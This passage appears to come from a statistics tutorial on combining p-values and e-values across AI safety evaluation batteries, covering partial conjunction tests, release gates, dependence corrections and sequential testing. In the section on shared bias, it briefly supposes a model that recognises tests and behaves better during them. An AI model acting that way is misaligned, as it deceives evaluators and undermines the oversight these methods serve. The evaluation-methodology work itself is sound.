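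The all-fail flag at the usual threshold of 0.05 is therefore an intersection-union test. It flags a model exactly at tolerance on all five evaluations only about once in 3.2 million times, but 5% of the time it flags a model that has four severe faults and is exactly at tolerance on the fifth evaluation. The 5% limit applies to the claim that all five evaluations show faults, which is much stronger than the claim that at least one does.

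The distinction between "at least one", "most" and "all" disappears if all five evaluations test the same hypothesis. The model is then outside tolerance on all of them or none, so rejecting the global null is enough to establish "all". Berger pointed out this difference in assumptions when comparing the test with Wilkinson's, which looks similar. Wilkinson assumed that the tests were independent and that each kept its error rate under the whole null hypothesis, not just under its own part of it. A battery that covers weapons, child safety and bias does not meet these assumptions, and a model may have anywhere from zero to five real faults.

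### Testing for at least r faults

An evaluator who wants to establish that most evaluations show real faults needs a test between these two. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller proposed one in 2008. Its null hypothesis, called the partial conjunction hypothesis, is that fewer than r of the K individual null hypotheses are false. Rejecting it supports the claim that at least r evaluations show real faults.

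The evaluator sorts the p-values, discards the r − 1 smallest and applies a rule for the global null to the K − r + 1 that remain. The discarded p-values could come from r − 1 real faults, which the null hypothesis allows, so the evidence for one more fault has to come from the rest. When r = 1, nothing is discarded and the test is an ordinary test of the global null. When r = K, only the largest p-value remains, which gives Berger's test.

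*Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) gives a short proof that combining the K − r + 1 largest p-values is a valid way to test for at least r real faults. If the model has fewer than r real faults, it is within tolerance on at least K − r + 1 evaluations. A valid rule for the global null, applied to K − r + 1 of these, would give a combined p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The K − r + 1 largest p-values in the whole battery are, rank by rank, at least as large as the ones in that set, so their combined p-value is also at least as large and falls below 0.05 no more often.

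With Fisher's formula, the test statistic is

X = −2 × (ln p₍ᵣ₎ + … + ln p₍K₎)

where p₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th smallest p-value, and the evaluator compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom. Bonferroni's rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, is simpler and does not require independence. It gives

overall p = (K − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎

To test for at least two faults in the running example, the evaluator discards 0.004. The other four p-values have a product of 0.000216, and Fisher's formula gives an overall p-value of 0.031. To test for at least three, the evaluator also discards 0.03. The remaining three have a product of 0.0072, and the overall p-value is 0.13.

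| Claim | P-values that remain | Fisher | Bonferroni | Global null, from the r-th smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | all five | 0.0019 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| At least 2 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.0085 |
| At least 3 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.0020 |
| At least 4 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.0067 |
| All 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.078 |

The right-hand column repeats the previous section's results for comparison. The correct p-value for the claim that most of the evaluations show real faults is about 65 times larger with Fisher's formula and 90 times larger with Bonferroni's. The model is very probably faulty, but the evidence for a fault on most evaluations is weak.

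Majority flags are also better justified in theory as tests of the partial conjunction hypothesis than as tests of the global null, where another test always does better. Wang and Owen prove that every admissible monotone test of the partial conjunction hypothesis has Benjamini and Heller's form or a generalisation of it that allows weights. Using Tippett's minimum rule in that form again gives a flag that counts failing tests, with a threshold of 0.017 instead of 0.189 for three out of five.

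Its conclusions can still seem odd. Wang and Owen compare two sets of results. The first has three p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fourth of 0.049, while the four smallest p-values in the second are all 0.048. The evidence for at least four effects is slightly stronger in the second set, although three effects in the first are beyond doubt. Wang and Owen explain that the test measures how many effects are real, not how large they are. For an AI model, severity usually matters at least as much as the count, so an evaluator should not use the number of proven faults as a measure of danger.

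The test also misses many faults. A model with three times the tolerated rate on all five 200-prompt evaluations has a 56% chance of failing each one, so it fails all five only about 5% of the time. Liang, Zhang and Janson (2024), in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning*, attribute this loss of power to the worst case that the standard tests are designed for, in which r − 1 effects are infinitely strong. In any other case the error rate is below 5%, often far below. Their alternative takes some of the ordered p-values as given and calculates how unusual the others are. It was almost always more powerful in their simulations, especially when effects were weak, but they derive it for independent, normally distributed scores.

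### A lower bound on the number of faults

An evaluator need not choose r in advance. They can instead test for at least one fault, then at least two, and so on, stopping at the first claim with an overall p-value above 0.05. The number of faults in the last claim before that one is a lower confidence bound on the number of real faults. In the running example, the bound is one with Bonferroni's formula and two with Fisher's, which gives a p-value of 0.031 for at least two faults and 0.13 for at least three.

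These tests need no correction, although several tests in a row normally would. Suppose the model has exactly two real faults. The evaluator can overstate the number only by rejecting the hypothesis that there are fewer than three. That hypothesis is true, so the probability of rejecting it is at most 5%, whatever happens in the other tests. By contrast, choosing r to suit the data in a test of the global null raised the false-alarm rate to 16.5%.

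The bound does not identify which evaluations show faults. Fisher's formula supports the claim that at least two of the five show real faults, but not that these are the two with the smallest p-values. To name them, an evaluator can use Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on until one is too large. Here 0.004 is below 0.01, but 0.03 is above 0.0125. The evaluator can therefore claim that at least two evaluations show faults, but can name only one of them.

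*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) was an early use of these methods to compare language software across datasets. Researchers in that field often test two programs on many datasets and count the ones with a significant difference. Dror and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 independent datasets with no real difference on any of them. The simple count exceeded the true number, zero, in 96.3% of the simulations. The bound did so in 2.1% with Fisher's formula and 0.1% with Bonferroni's. When they made two groups of 33 datasets positively correlated, Bonferroni's figure stayed within the limit at 4.6%, but Fisher's rose to 23.4%.

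The bound can also be higher than the count. In one of their comparisons, between two programs that analyse sentence structure, seven types of text gave p-values from 0.0046 to 0.166. Only two were below 0.05, but the bound from Fisher's formula was five. None of the three largest p-values, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662, is significant on its own, but three independent results that small are unlikely if the programs do not differ on any of the three types of text. A developer could not dismiss a similar set of safety results by pointing out that only two tests had failed.

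Their comparison of two part-of-speech taggers on 23 languages shows why it matters whether p-values are one-sided or two-sided. Eleven languages had p-values below 0.05, Bonferroni's bound was 6 and Fisher's was 16. But the rival tagger was more accurate on three of the six languages identified by Holm's procedure (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The bounds therefore count languages on which the taggers differ, regardless of which is better. Two-sided p-values in a safety battery would similarly count an exceptionally safe result as a fault.

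### Evidence that a model is safe

All these tests are designed to detect faults. To show that a model is safe, the evaluator must reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the model's true unsafe rate is at or above tolerance.

Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers to 200 prompts and the tolerance is 1%. A model with a true unsafe-answer rate of exactly 1% would do this with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.134. This is the p-value for the best possible result, so a 200-prompt evaluation cannot establish a rate below 1% at the 5% level. Doing so takes at least 299 prompts with no unsafe answers, the same figure Kaur gives. With one unsafe answer the evaluator needs 473 prompts, and with two, 628.

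The number of clean answers needed is roughly three divided by the tolerated rate, so a tolerance of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000. Kaur argues that no feasible benchmark is large enough to provide this evidence for sufficiently rare harms, and that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. For more common harms, the calculation is practical. The evaluation protocol in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies it to the evaluator's own false detections. There were none among 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Under the protocol, this counts as confirmation of safety only because the limit is below a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand.

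An evaluation large enough to test both null hypotheses has three possible outcomes. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 1%, four or fewer unsafe answers establish that the model is within tolerance, 16 or more establish that it is not, and five to 15 establish neither. In the running example, even the best result, a p-value of 0.60 against "safe", corresponds to roughly 0.40 against "unsafe", so none of the three tests that did not fail gives evidence that the model is safe.

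### Two kinds of pass-all gate

Berger devised the intersection-union test for a buyer deciding whether to accept a product. The example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard sets nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, colours that do not run and a flammability test. The fabric is acceptable only if it meets all nine, so the null hypothesis is that it fails at least one. The buyer tests each requirement at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if every test shows that the fabric meets the requirement.

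By the same proof as before, the probability of accepting unacceptable fabric, which quality engineers call the consumer's risk, is then at most 5%. Berger points out that a realistic joint model of the nine measurements would be very hard to build, because some are counts, others are continuous and several are probably correlated. The buyer does not need such a model, which is a considerable practical advantage for safety batteries too, since they have the same mixture of measurements.

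A pass-all gate for AI models can work this way, releasing a model only if every evaluation provides evidence that the model is within tolerance. But a gate that releases a model if no test fails is equivalent to the one-fail flag, because it holds back any model that fails at least one test. The table compares the two gates for a battery of five evaluations, with a tolerance of 1% and tests at the 5% level. The faulty model has an unsafe rate of 3% on one evaluation and zero on the other four. The good model has a rate of 0.1% on all five, and its evaluations are independent.

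| Prompts per evaluation | Faulty model released if no test fails | Faulty model released only on evidence | Good model released if no test fails | Good model released only on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 200 | 44% | 0% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 299 | 21% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 98% |

With small evaluations, a gate that blocks a model only on evidence of failure lets most faulty models through, while a gate that passes a model only on evidence of safety stops every model, good or bad. Developers therefore benefit from running fewer prompts under the first gate and more under the second. The second gate's drawback is what Berger calls the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting an acceptable product. This risk grows with the number of evaluations because a good model has to pass every one.

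*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) makes the same distinction for new versions of a model. In its worked example, the new version's true score is 0.20 below the old one's, the tolerated drop is 0.05 and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.10. A gate that blocks a version only when it detects harm releases this one 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a gate that requires evidence that the drop is within tolerance. The paper's simulated upgrades show a similar contrast.

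Correcting for multiple tests makes the first gate even weaker. With five 200-prompt evaluations, a Bonferroni correction lowers each test's p-value threshold to 0.01, so a failure takes seven unsafe answers instead of six. The faulty model's chance of release rises from 44% to 61%. The correction protects developers from false alarms, but an evaluator who adds it for rigour may not notice that it also lets more faulty models through.

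The evidence-based gate needs a correction for the number of models tested, but not for the number of evaluations. If a developer tests several versions and releases any that passes, each faulty version has its own chance of passing by luck. Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer either divide the 5% among the versions, or fix their order in advance, test each at 5% and stop at the first one that does not pass. Retesting a rejected model after repairing it counts as a new attempt and needs new data or a plan made beforehand.

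The choice of null hypothesis determines which error the evaluator limits to 5% and which depends on the size of the evaluation. Some regulators have deliberately reversed the usual choice. For field studies of pesticides and bees, the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts from the assumption that the product causes harm, because earlier tests have not excluded the risk. It notes that under the standard approach, people often take a failure to disprove "no effect" to mean that there are no effects at all. An AI evaluator could likewise use "safe" as the null hypothesis for a quick screening and then "unsafe" for the decision to release.

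Neither null hypothesis accounts for an evaluation that cannot find the fault. Senn (1993) described this problem for drug trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, where finding no difference does not prove that the trial could have found one. Likewise, 299 clean answers may mean that the model is safe or that the prompts were too easy to refuse. Kaur's calculations show that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the method of attack. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety.

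## Combining p-values that are not independent

Berger's intersection-union test stays valid when evaluations share prompts or a judge, but Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas do not, because both assume that the p-values are independent. When p-values are positively dependent, a chance result that makes one small tends to make the others small too, so the formulas count some of the evidence more than once.

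In the extreme case, the second test repeats the first. Suppose an evaluation gives p = 0.06 and the evaluator enters the same result again under another name. The repeated result adds no information, yet Fisher's formula gives a combined p-value of 0.024 and Stouffer's gives 0.014, so both rules now flag the model. If the evaluator entered results twice for every model at the tolerated rate, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 9.3% with Fisher's rule and 12.2% with Stouffer's. With five copies of one test, the rates would be 16% and 23%.

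The error comes from the variance of the sum. The sum of two independent standard normal scores has a variance of 2, which is why Stouffer's rule divides by √2. If the two scores are identical, their sum has a variance of 4, so large sums are more common than they would be if the scores were independent. Similarly, Fisher's sum for two identical tests still has an average of 4, but its variance is 16 instead of 8.

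### Correcting for known correlations

Brown's method keeps Fisher's sum X and changes the distribution that the evaluator compares it with. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, give the steps. The average of X is 2K whatever the dependence, but its variance gains a term for each pair of tests:

Var(X) = 4K + 2 × Σ Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

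The method then treats X as c times a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom, and chooses c and f to match the average and the variance:

c = Var(X) / 4K and f = 8K² / Var(X)

For two identical tests, both c and f are 2, and the method returns the original 0.06. In the running example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.60, Fisher's overall p-value was 0.0019. Brown's method raises it to 0.017 if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.030 if the correlation is 0.5. The equivalent correction to Stouffer's rule divides the sum of the scores by √(K + K(K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the common correlation. This gives overall p-values of 0.022 and 0.042 for the same two correlations. The rule no longer flags the model if the correlation is above about 0.57.

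Cinar and Viechtbauer tested these corrections on 30,910 human genes, using the real correlations between variants of each gene. Without a correction, Fisher's and Stouffer's rules raised too many false alarms and Bonferroni's raised too few, and both problems got worse as the dependence got stronger. Brown's method had an average false-alarm rate of 5%, and its rate varied least from gene to gene. But it did worse when they applied the formula for one-sided tests to two-sided p-values.

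A simpler correction replaces K with an estimate of the "effective number of tests". Cinar and Viechtbauer compared four ways of estimating it. For one gene with 23 variants, the estimates ranged from 13 to 20, and Bonferroni's overall p-value ranged from 0.039 to 0.060, so the choice of estimate determined whether the result was significant. None of the four brought Fisher's or Stouffer's false-alarm rate close enough to 5%.

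Geneticists can look up correlations in reference populations, but a safety evaluator would have to estimate them. The evaluator needs the correlation between the chance errors of two evaluations of the same model. A correlation between scores across many models is a different quantity, because it also reflects real differences between the models.

### Rules that hold under any dependence

An evaluator who does not know the correlations between the p-values can use a rule that is valid for any correlations. The simplest is Bonferroni's rule, which gives 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 for the running example. It is valid because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

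In 1978, Rüger extended this to the r-th smallest p-value. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give the rule as

overall p = (K / r) × p₍ᵣ₎

The proof does not assume that the p-values are independent. If the model is within tolerance on all K evaluations, each p-value is at or below a threshold t with probability at most t, so the expected number at or below t is at most Kt. The probability that r or more are at or below t is therefore at most Kt/r, because a higher probability would make the expected number exceed Kt.

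For a majority of five tests, the rule gives a combined p-value of (5/3) × 0.06 = 0.10, so it does not flag the model. To keep its false-alarm rate to 5% under any dependence, the majority flag must require three p-values at or below 0.03. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the rate is 0.12% for independent tests but can reach 8.3% if exactly three tests fail whenever any test fails.

Without the independence assumption, the majority rule's overall p-value rises from 0.0020 to 0.10, a factor of 50, while the minimum rule's rises only from 0.0198 to 0.0200. The majority rule's p-value is small under independence only because three independent tests rarely give small p-values together. If the tests are copies of each other, three p-values of 0.06 or less are as likely as one. The minimum rule needs only one small p-value, and additional ones don't strengthen its result. Its overall p-value is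 largest when no two tests ever give small p-values together, which is already almost true of independent tests with strict thresholds.

In *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues define a rule's "price for validity" as the threshold it could use under a particular assumption about dependence, divided by the stricter threshold it needs with no assumption. For 50 independent tests at the 1% level, the price is 1.005 for the minimum and about 70 for the geometric mean, which is Fisher's rule in another form. For the running example's five tests at the 5% level, it is 1.02 for the minimum, 6.3 for the majority and 11 for the maximum.

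If the five tests are identical, Bonferroni's rule has a real false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, and it misses faults that a single test would have caught. Rüger's rule can do better when several p-values are moderately small. For example, three p-values of 0.02 and two of 0.5 give a combined p-value of 0.033 under Rüger's rule with r = 3, but 0.10 under Bonferroni's. Rüger's rule still tests only the global null, so a claim of three real faults needs the partial conjunction test.

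The evaluator has to choose r beforehand here too. Hommel's rule lets the evaluator choose r after seeing the p-values, but it multiplies the smallest of the K results (one for each r) by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.28 for five tests. In the running example, this raises 0.02 to 0.046. Simes showed that independent tests do not need the multiplier, and Chen and colleagues note that this also holds for many kinds of positive dependence. Simes's result is never larger than Bonferroni's, so it is an easy improvement for an evaluator who is confident that the dependence is of that kind.

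### Averaging the p-values

Averaging is perhaps the most natural way to combine p-values, but the average is not a valid p-value. Suppose that whenever one p-value is below 0.05, a second equals 0.05 minus the first, and that otherwise the two are equal. Each is a valid p-value on its own, but their average is 0.025 or less 5% of the time, and a valid p-value would be that low at most 2.5% of the time. Doubling the average corrects this, and Vovk and Wang report that no smaller factor works in general.

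Twice the average is 0.36 in the running example. This rule works poorly for safety batteries because it flags the model only if the five p-values sum to 0.125 or less, so a single p-value of 0.13 prevents a flag however small the other four are. The geometric mean must be multiplied by *e* (about 2.7), which gives 0.17 in the example.

### The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination

The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest p-values:

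harmonic mean = K / (1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K)

The harmonic mean of the p-values is 0.016 in the running example, where the p-value of 0.004 contributes 250 to a denominator of 307. Wilson (2019) proposed the method in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* as a more powerful alternative to Bonferroni's correction that is robust to positive dependence. Reading the harmonic mean directly as a p-value gives slightly too many false alarms, so Wilson calculated stricter thresholds, such as 0.040 instead of 0.05 for ten tests.

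Statisticians soon disputed how far this robustness goes. In a letter, Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols alleged four errors in the paper and offered a model of dependence as a counterexample. Wilson rejected all four in *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests* (2019), but acknowledged two other errors and accepted that the letter had exposed limitations of the method. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) shows that under several kinds of dependence the uncorrected harmonic mean is too small at every significance level.

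Vovk and Wang's worst-case correction is valid under any dependence. For five p-values, their formula gives a factor of 3.56, which raises the running example's result to 0.058, so the model is no longer flagged. Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, defends thresholds that formally assume independence, arguing that they tolerate some dependence in practice. That is a weak assurance for a rule meant to guarantee a false-alarm rate. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.02 here without any assumption about dependence.

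The Cauchy combination test converts each p-value to a score that is very large when p is near zero, and averages the scores:

T = (1/K) × Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

overall p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

Under the global null, each score has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of several such scores has the same distribution as each one if the scores are independent or if they are all equal. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) points out that the test therefore has exactly the right false-alarm rate in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule based on a generalised mean has this property for every number of tests. In the running example, T is 19.3 and the overall p-value is 0.016.

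Between the extremes, the Cauchy combination test is only approximate. Its general guarantee applies as the significance level approaches zero, but evaluators usually use 0.05. In the simulations of *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023), no rule of this family kept the false-alarm rate strictly within 5% when the correlation was 0.5. Ota (2026) explains why in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*. A factor common to all the tests shifts the whole distribution of the test statistic T, and the shift grows with the number of tests. With an enormous number of tests and a weak common correlation, the false-alarm rate can approach 50%. Five tests are far from that limit, but Ota's result shows that the Cauchy test is not safe under every form of dependence.

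The gain in power over Bonferroni's rule is also smaller than it seems. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* that the gain disappears at very strict significance levels unless extremely small p-values tend to occur together. With normally distributed scores, this happens only if the scores are perfectly correlated.

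A more serious problem for safety testing is that the Cauchy test gives a p-value near 1 a huge negative score. The very clean fifth evaluation, with a p-value of 0.9998, raised Stouffer's overall p-value to 0.062. It raises the Cauchy test's from 0.016 to 0.999, which hides every failure. As with Stouffer's rule, an evaluation with no unsafe answers scores minus infinity. The harmonic mean does not have this problem, and Gui and colleagues recommend versions of the Cauchy test that cut off the negative scores.

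| Rule | Assumption about dependence | Overall p-value | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | independence | 0.0019 | up |
| Brown | correlation of 0.5 between all pairs | 0.030 | up |
| Cauchy | approximate | 0.016 | up |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | approximate | 0.016 | up |
| Bonferroni | none | 0.020 | up |
| Harmonic mean × 3.56 | none | 0.058 | down |
| Rüger, r = 3 | none | 0.10 | down |
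| Geometric mean × 2.7 | none | 0.17 | down |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | none | 0.36 | down |

### P-values in a random order

Some batteries repeat one procedure, for example by drawing several random subsets of the same prompts. The p-values are then exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2025), in *Combining exchangeable p-values*, use this to improve several of the rules above. For example, the evaluator can double the smallest of the running averages (the first p-value, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on) instead of doubling the average of all K. The overall p-value is still valid, even if the evaluator keeps adding p-values and stops at any point.

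The same method improves Rüger's rule for r above 1, but not Bonferroni's. In one example, where three p-values are independent 90% of the time and identical otherwise, it raises the majority rule's chance of detecting a real effect from 51% to 62%.

The p-values must be combined in the order they arrived or in a random order. Gasparin and colleagues point out that shuffling makes any set of p-values exchangeable, so the method also applies to quite different evaluations. But the result then depends on the shuffle. In the running example, the improved averaging rule gives a combined p-value between 0.008 and 0.36, and it flags the model in a quarter of the 120 possible orders. A decision to restrict or release a model should not depend on a random shuffle. Gasparin and colleagues also note that an evaluator could reshuffle until the preferred answer appeared. The method is much better suited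 to repeated runs that arrive in a natural order.

### E-values

Many of these difficulties disappear if the evaluator reports an e-value instead of a p-value. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, describe it as the payout from a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the model is within tolerance, the evaluator cannot expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence that the model is outside it.

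A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above 1. An evaluator who flags models with an e-value of 20 or more therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. For the same reason, 1 divided by the e-value is a valid p-value.

A safety evaluation can produce an e-value from a likelihood ratio. Suppose the tolerated rate is 1% and the evaluator wants to detect a rate of 3%. The bet starts at 1. Each unsafe answer multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each safe answer by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, which is 1 before rounding. At lower rates it is less than 1. For six unsafe answers in 200, the e-value is

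3⁶ × (0.97/0.99)¹⁹⁴ = 13.9

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.072, which is weaker evidence than the 0.016 from the binomial test. The evaluator loses some power but can combine results in simpler ways.

If e-values are independent, their product is also an e-value, as if the evaluator reinvested the winnings of each bet in the next. The average of e-values is an e-value however they depend on each other, because each has an expected value of at most 1 and so does their average. No factor of 2 or 3.56 is needed. If the second test merely repeats the first, the average of 13.9 and 13.9 is still 13.9, which is correct because the repeat adds no evidence. Multiplying them would give 193, counting the same evidence twice as Fisher's method does.

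An evaluator who has only p-values can convert them to e-values, for instance with the formula 1/(2√p). In the running example this gives 7.9, 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.6. Their product is 33.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.030, and their average is 2.9, which corresponds to 0.34. On a scale by Harold Jeffreys that Vovk and Wang quote, the product is very strong evidence against the null hypothesis and the average is barely worth mentioning. Allowing for unknown dependence therefore still weakens the evidence when the evaluator uses e-values.

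### Adding tests after seeing early results

E-values help most clearly when an evaluator has not fixed the battery in advance. Suppose they run one test at the 5% level and, if it does not fail, run a second of the same size and apply Stouffer's rule to both. A tolerable model then has two chances to fail, so the false-alarm rate is about 8%, and more rounds raise it further.

Multiplying e-values avoids this. The e-values only have to be sequential, not independent, meaning that each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the results before it. So the evaluator can use early results to decide which evaluation to run next, how large to make it and when to stop. If the model is within tolerance throughout, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

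In the example above, the e-value of 13.9 is too low to justify a flag. The evaluator still suspects a fault, runs 200 fresh prompts and finds four more unsafe answers. The second e-value is 1.48, which brings the product to 20.6, so the evaluator flags the model. If the evaluator had planned 400 prompts from the start, ten unsafe answers would have given a p-value of about 0.008, compared with 0.048 from the e-value. The e-value gives the larger figure because it allows the evaluator to decide whether to continue after seeing the first result. This applies to the product of the e-values, not to their average, and only if the added prompts are new.

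*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rankings of language models. An e-process is an e-value that the evaluator updates as data arrive and can check at any time. The method runs a whole benchmark repeatedly, keeps an e-process for each claim that one model is better than another, and reports a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to allow for the number of comparisons. The probability of ever reporting a false claim stays below a fixed limit, however often someone checks the ranking.

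They tested ten models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two complete runs were enough to settle 41 of the 45 pairs of models, 67% fewer runs than the best competing method needed. Nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs, always because three closely matched models changed places. These benchmarks test ability, but the same calculation would work for rates of unsafe behavior.

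The method allows any dependence within a block of questions, such as the turns of one conversation, but requires independence between blocks and between runs. Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can verify this independence from the scores alone. For example, runs with different random seeds may share a cache or a source of randomness in the judge. If independence between blocks is doubtful, they advise treating each complete run as a single block, though this gives weaker evidence.

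### A bias shared by every test

All these rules, including those that allow any dependence, assume that each p-value or e-value is valid on its own. Dependence is a relationship between the tests' chance errors. A bias that moves every result in the same direction is a different problem, and no combination formula can detect or remove it.

Suppose five evaluations of 200 prompts each use the earlier judge, whose errors make a model at the tolerated rate of 1% appear to give 2.96% unsafe answers. If the evaluator applies Bonferroni's rule without correcting for these errors, the rule flags the model 91% of the time instead of 5%, even if the evaluations are otherwise independent.

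More data make this worse. With the bets described above, the same model would typically reach an e-value of about 300,000 after 1,000 prompts. A bias can also hide faults, for instance when the model recognises tests and behaves better in all of them. Every p-value is then too large, and adding evaluations with the same weakness makes the model look safer. To find either bias, the evaluator needs information from outside the battery, such as human labels for a sample of the answers or records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

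## Calculated and simulated error rates of the three flags

Even without shared bias, a battery can miss a fault, and how often it does depends on the rule and on how many of the evaluations the fault affects. We can calculate both effects for five independent tests, each with 80% power at the 0.05 level. To compare the flags fairly, we set the overall false-alarm rate of each to 5%, which requires the per-test thresholds of 0.0102, 0.189 and 0.549 derived earlier.

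### Faults on one evaluation and faults on all five

If the scores are normally distributed, 80% power means that the fault raises the average z-score by 2.49. The p-value of a faulty evaluation then falls below the threshold 57% of the time for the one-fail flag, 95% for the majority flag and 99.5% for the all-fail flag. If the model is exactly at tolerance on an evaluation, this probability equals the threshold itself. Song and Tseng give a formula for the power when m of the K evaluations have a fault, which comes to

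power = Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) × P(at least r − j of the other K − m tests fail), summed from j = 0 to j = m

Here b is the chance that a faulty evaluation's p-value falls below the threshold. The table applies the formula to the five tests and adds Stouffer's rule for comparison.

| Evaluations with a fault | One-fail | Majority | All-fail | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
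| 1 | 58% | 16% | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | 82% | 43% | 16% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When a fault affects all five evaluations, each flag catches it at least about 98% of the time, so the choice of flag hardly matters. For a fault that only one evaluation can detect, the one-fail flag is more than three times as likely to catch it as the majority flag and six times as likely as the all-fail flag.

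The majority flag usually misses isolated faults because it also needs low p-values from two of the other four evaluations, where the model is within tolerance. Two or more of those four fall below 0.189 by chance only 16.5% of the time. The all-fail flag needs all four to fall below 0.549, which happens 9.1% of the time. A more severe fault or a larger evaluation cannot raise the power above these figures. Song and Tseng prove more generally that, as the samples grow, the power approaches 100% if r is no larger than the number of real effects. Otherwise it approaches a lower limit, which falls as r rises.

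An evaluator who doesn't know how many evaluations a fault is likely to affect can still calculate which mix of shared and isolated faults would justify each flag. The majority flag catches faults that affect all five evaluations 1.4 percentage points more often than the one-fail flag, but catches isolated faults 43 points less often. It catches more faults overall only if shared faults are at least 31 times as common as isolated ones. Even then, Stouffer's rule would be better, since it beats the majority flag in every row of the table. This quantifies the earlier theoretical objection to using a majority flag to test the global null.

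These results depend heavily on the assumed power of 80%. Among the eight suites in Kaur's power calculations, AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, had 22.6% power and HarmBench had 18.7%. If each of the five tests had 20% power, the majority flag would catch a shared fault 44% of the time, the all-fail flag 38% and the one-fail flag 28%. All three would catch an isolated fault between 7% and 10% of the time, barely more often than they flag a tolerable model. The majority flag would be better than the one-fail flag unless isolated faults were more than about 12 times as common as shared ones. Rules that pool evidence therefore work better when tests are weak, and Stouffer's rule would again do better than all three flags, catching a shared fault 56% of the time. Isolated faults require larger evaluations, because no rule catches them well with tests this weak.

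The table also assumes that the model is exactly at tolerance wherever it has no fault. A real model is more likely to be comfortably within tolerance on most evaluations. If it is one standard error safer than the tolerance on the four unaffected evaluations, the one-fail flag still catches an isolated fault 57% of the time, but the other rules almost always miss it: the majority flag's chance of catching it falls from 16% to 0.5%, the all-fail flag's from 9% to 0.1% and Stouffer's from 30% to 1%.

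Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer (2017), in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis*, found the same pattern in simulations of ten tests. They divided a fixed total effect among one, three, five or all ten tests. The rules based on the smallest p-values did best when only one test had a real effect, and those based on sums did best when all ten did. When they moved the unaffected tests well inside the null hypothesis, Fisher's rule lost much of its power to detect a single effect, while Bonferroni's hardly changed.

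They also propose a rule for people who cannot predict the spread. It adds up −ln p for the smallest p-value, then for the two smallest, and so on up to all ten. It then takes the sum that is most unusual under the global null and uses simulation to correct for having chosen it. With 100 observations per test, the rule's lowest power across all possible spreads was 63%, compared with 49% for Fisher's rule, 41% for Bonferroni's and 24% for Stouffer's. The rule assumes independent p-values and, like the one-fail flag, supports only the claim that there is a fault somewhere.

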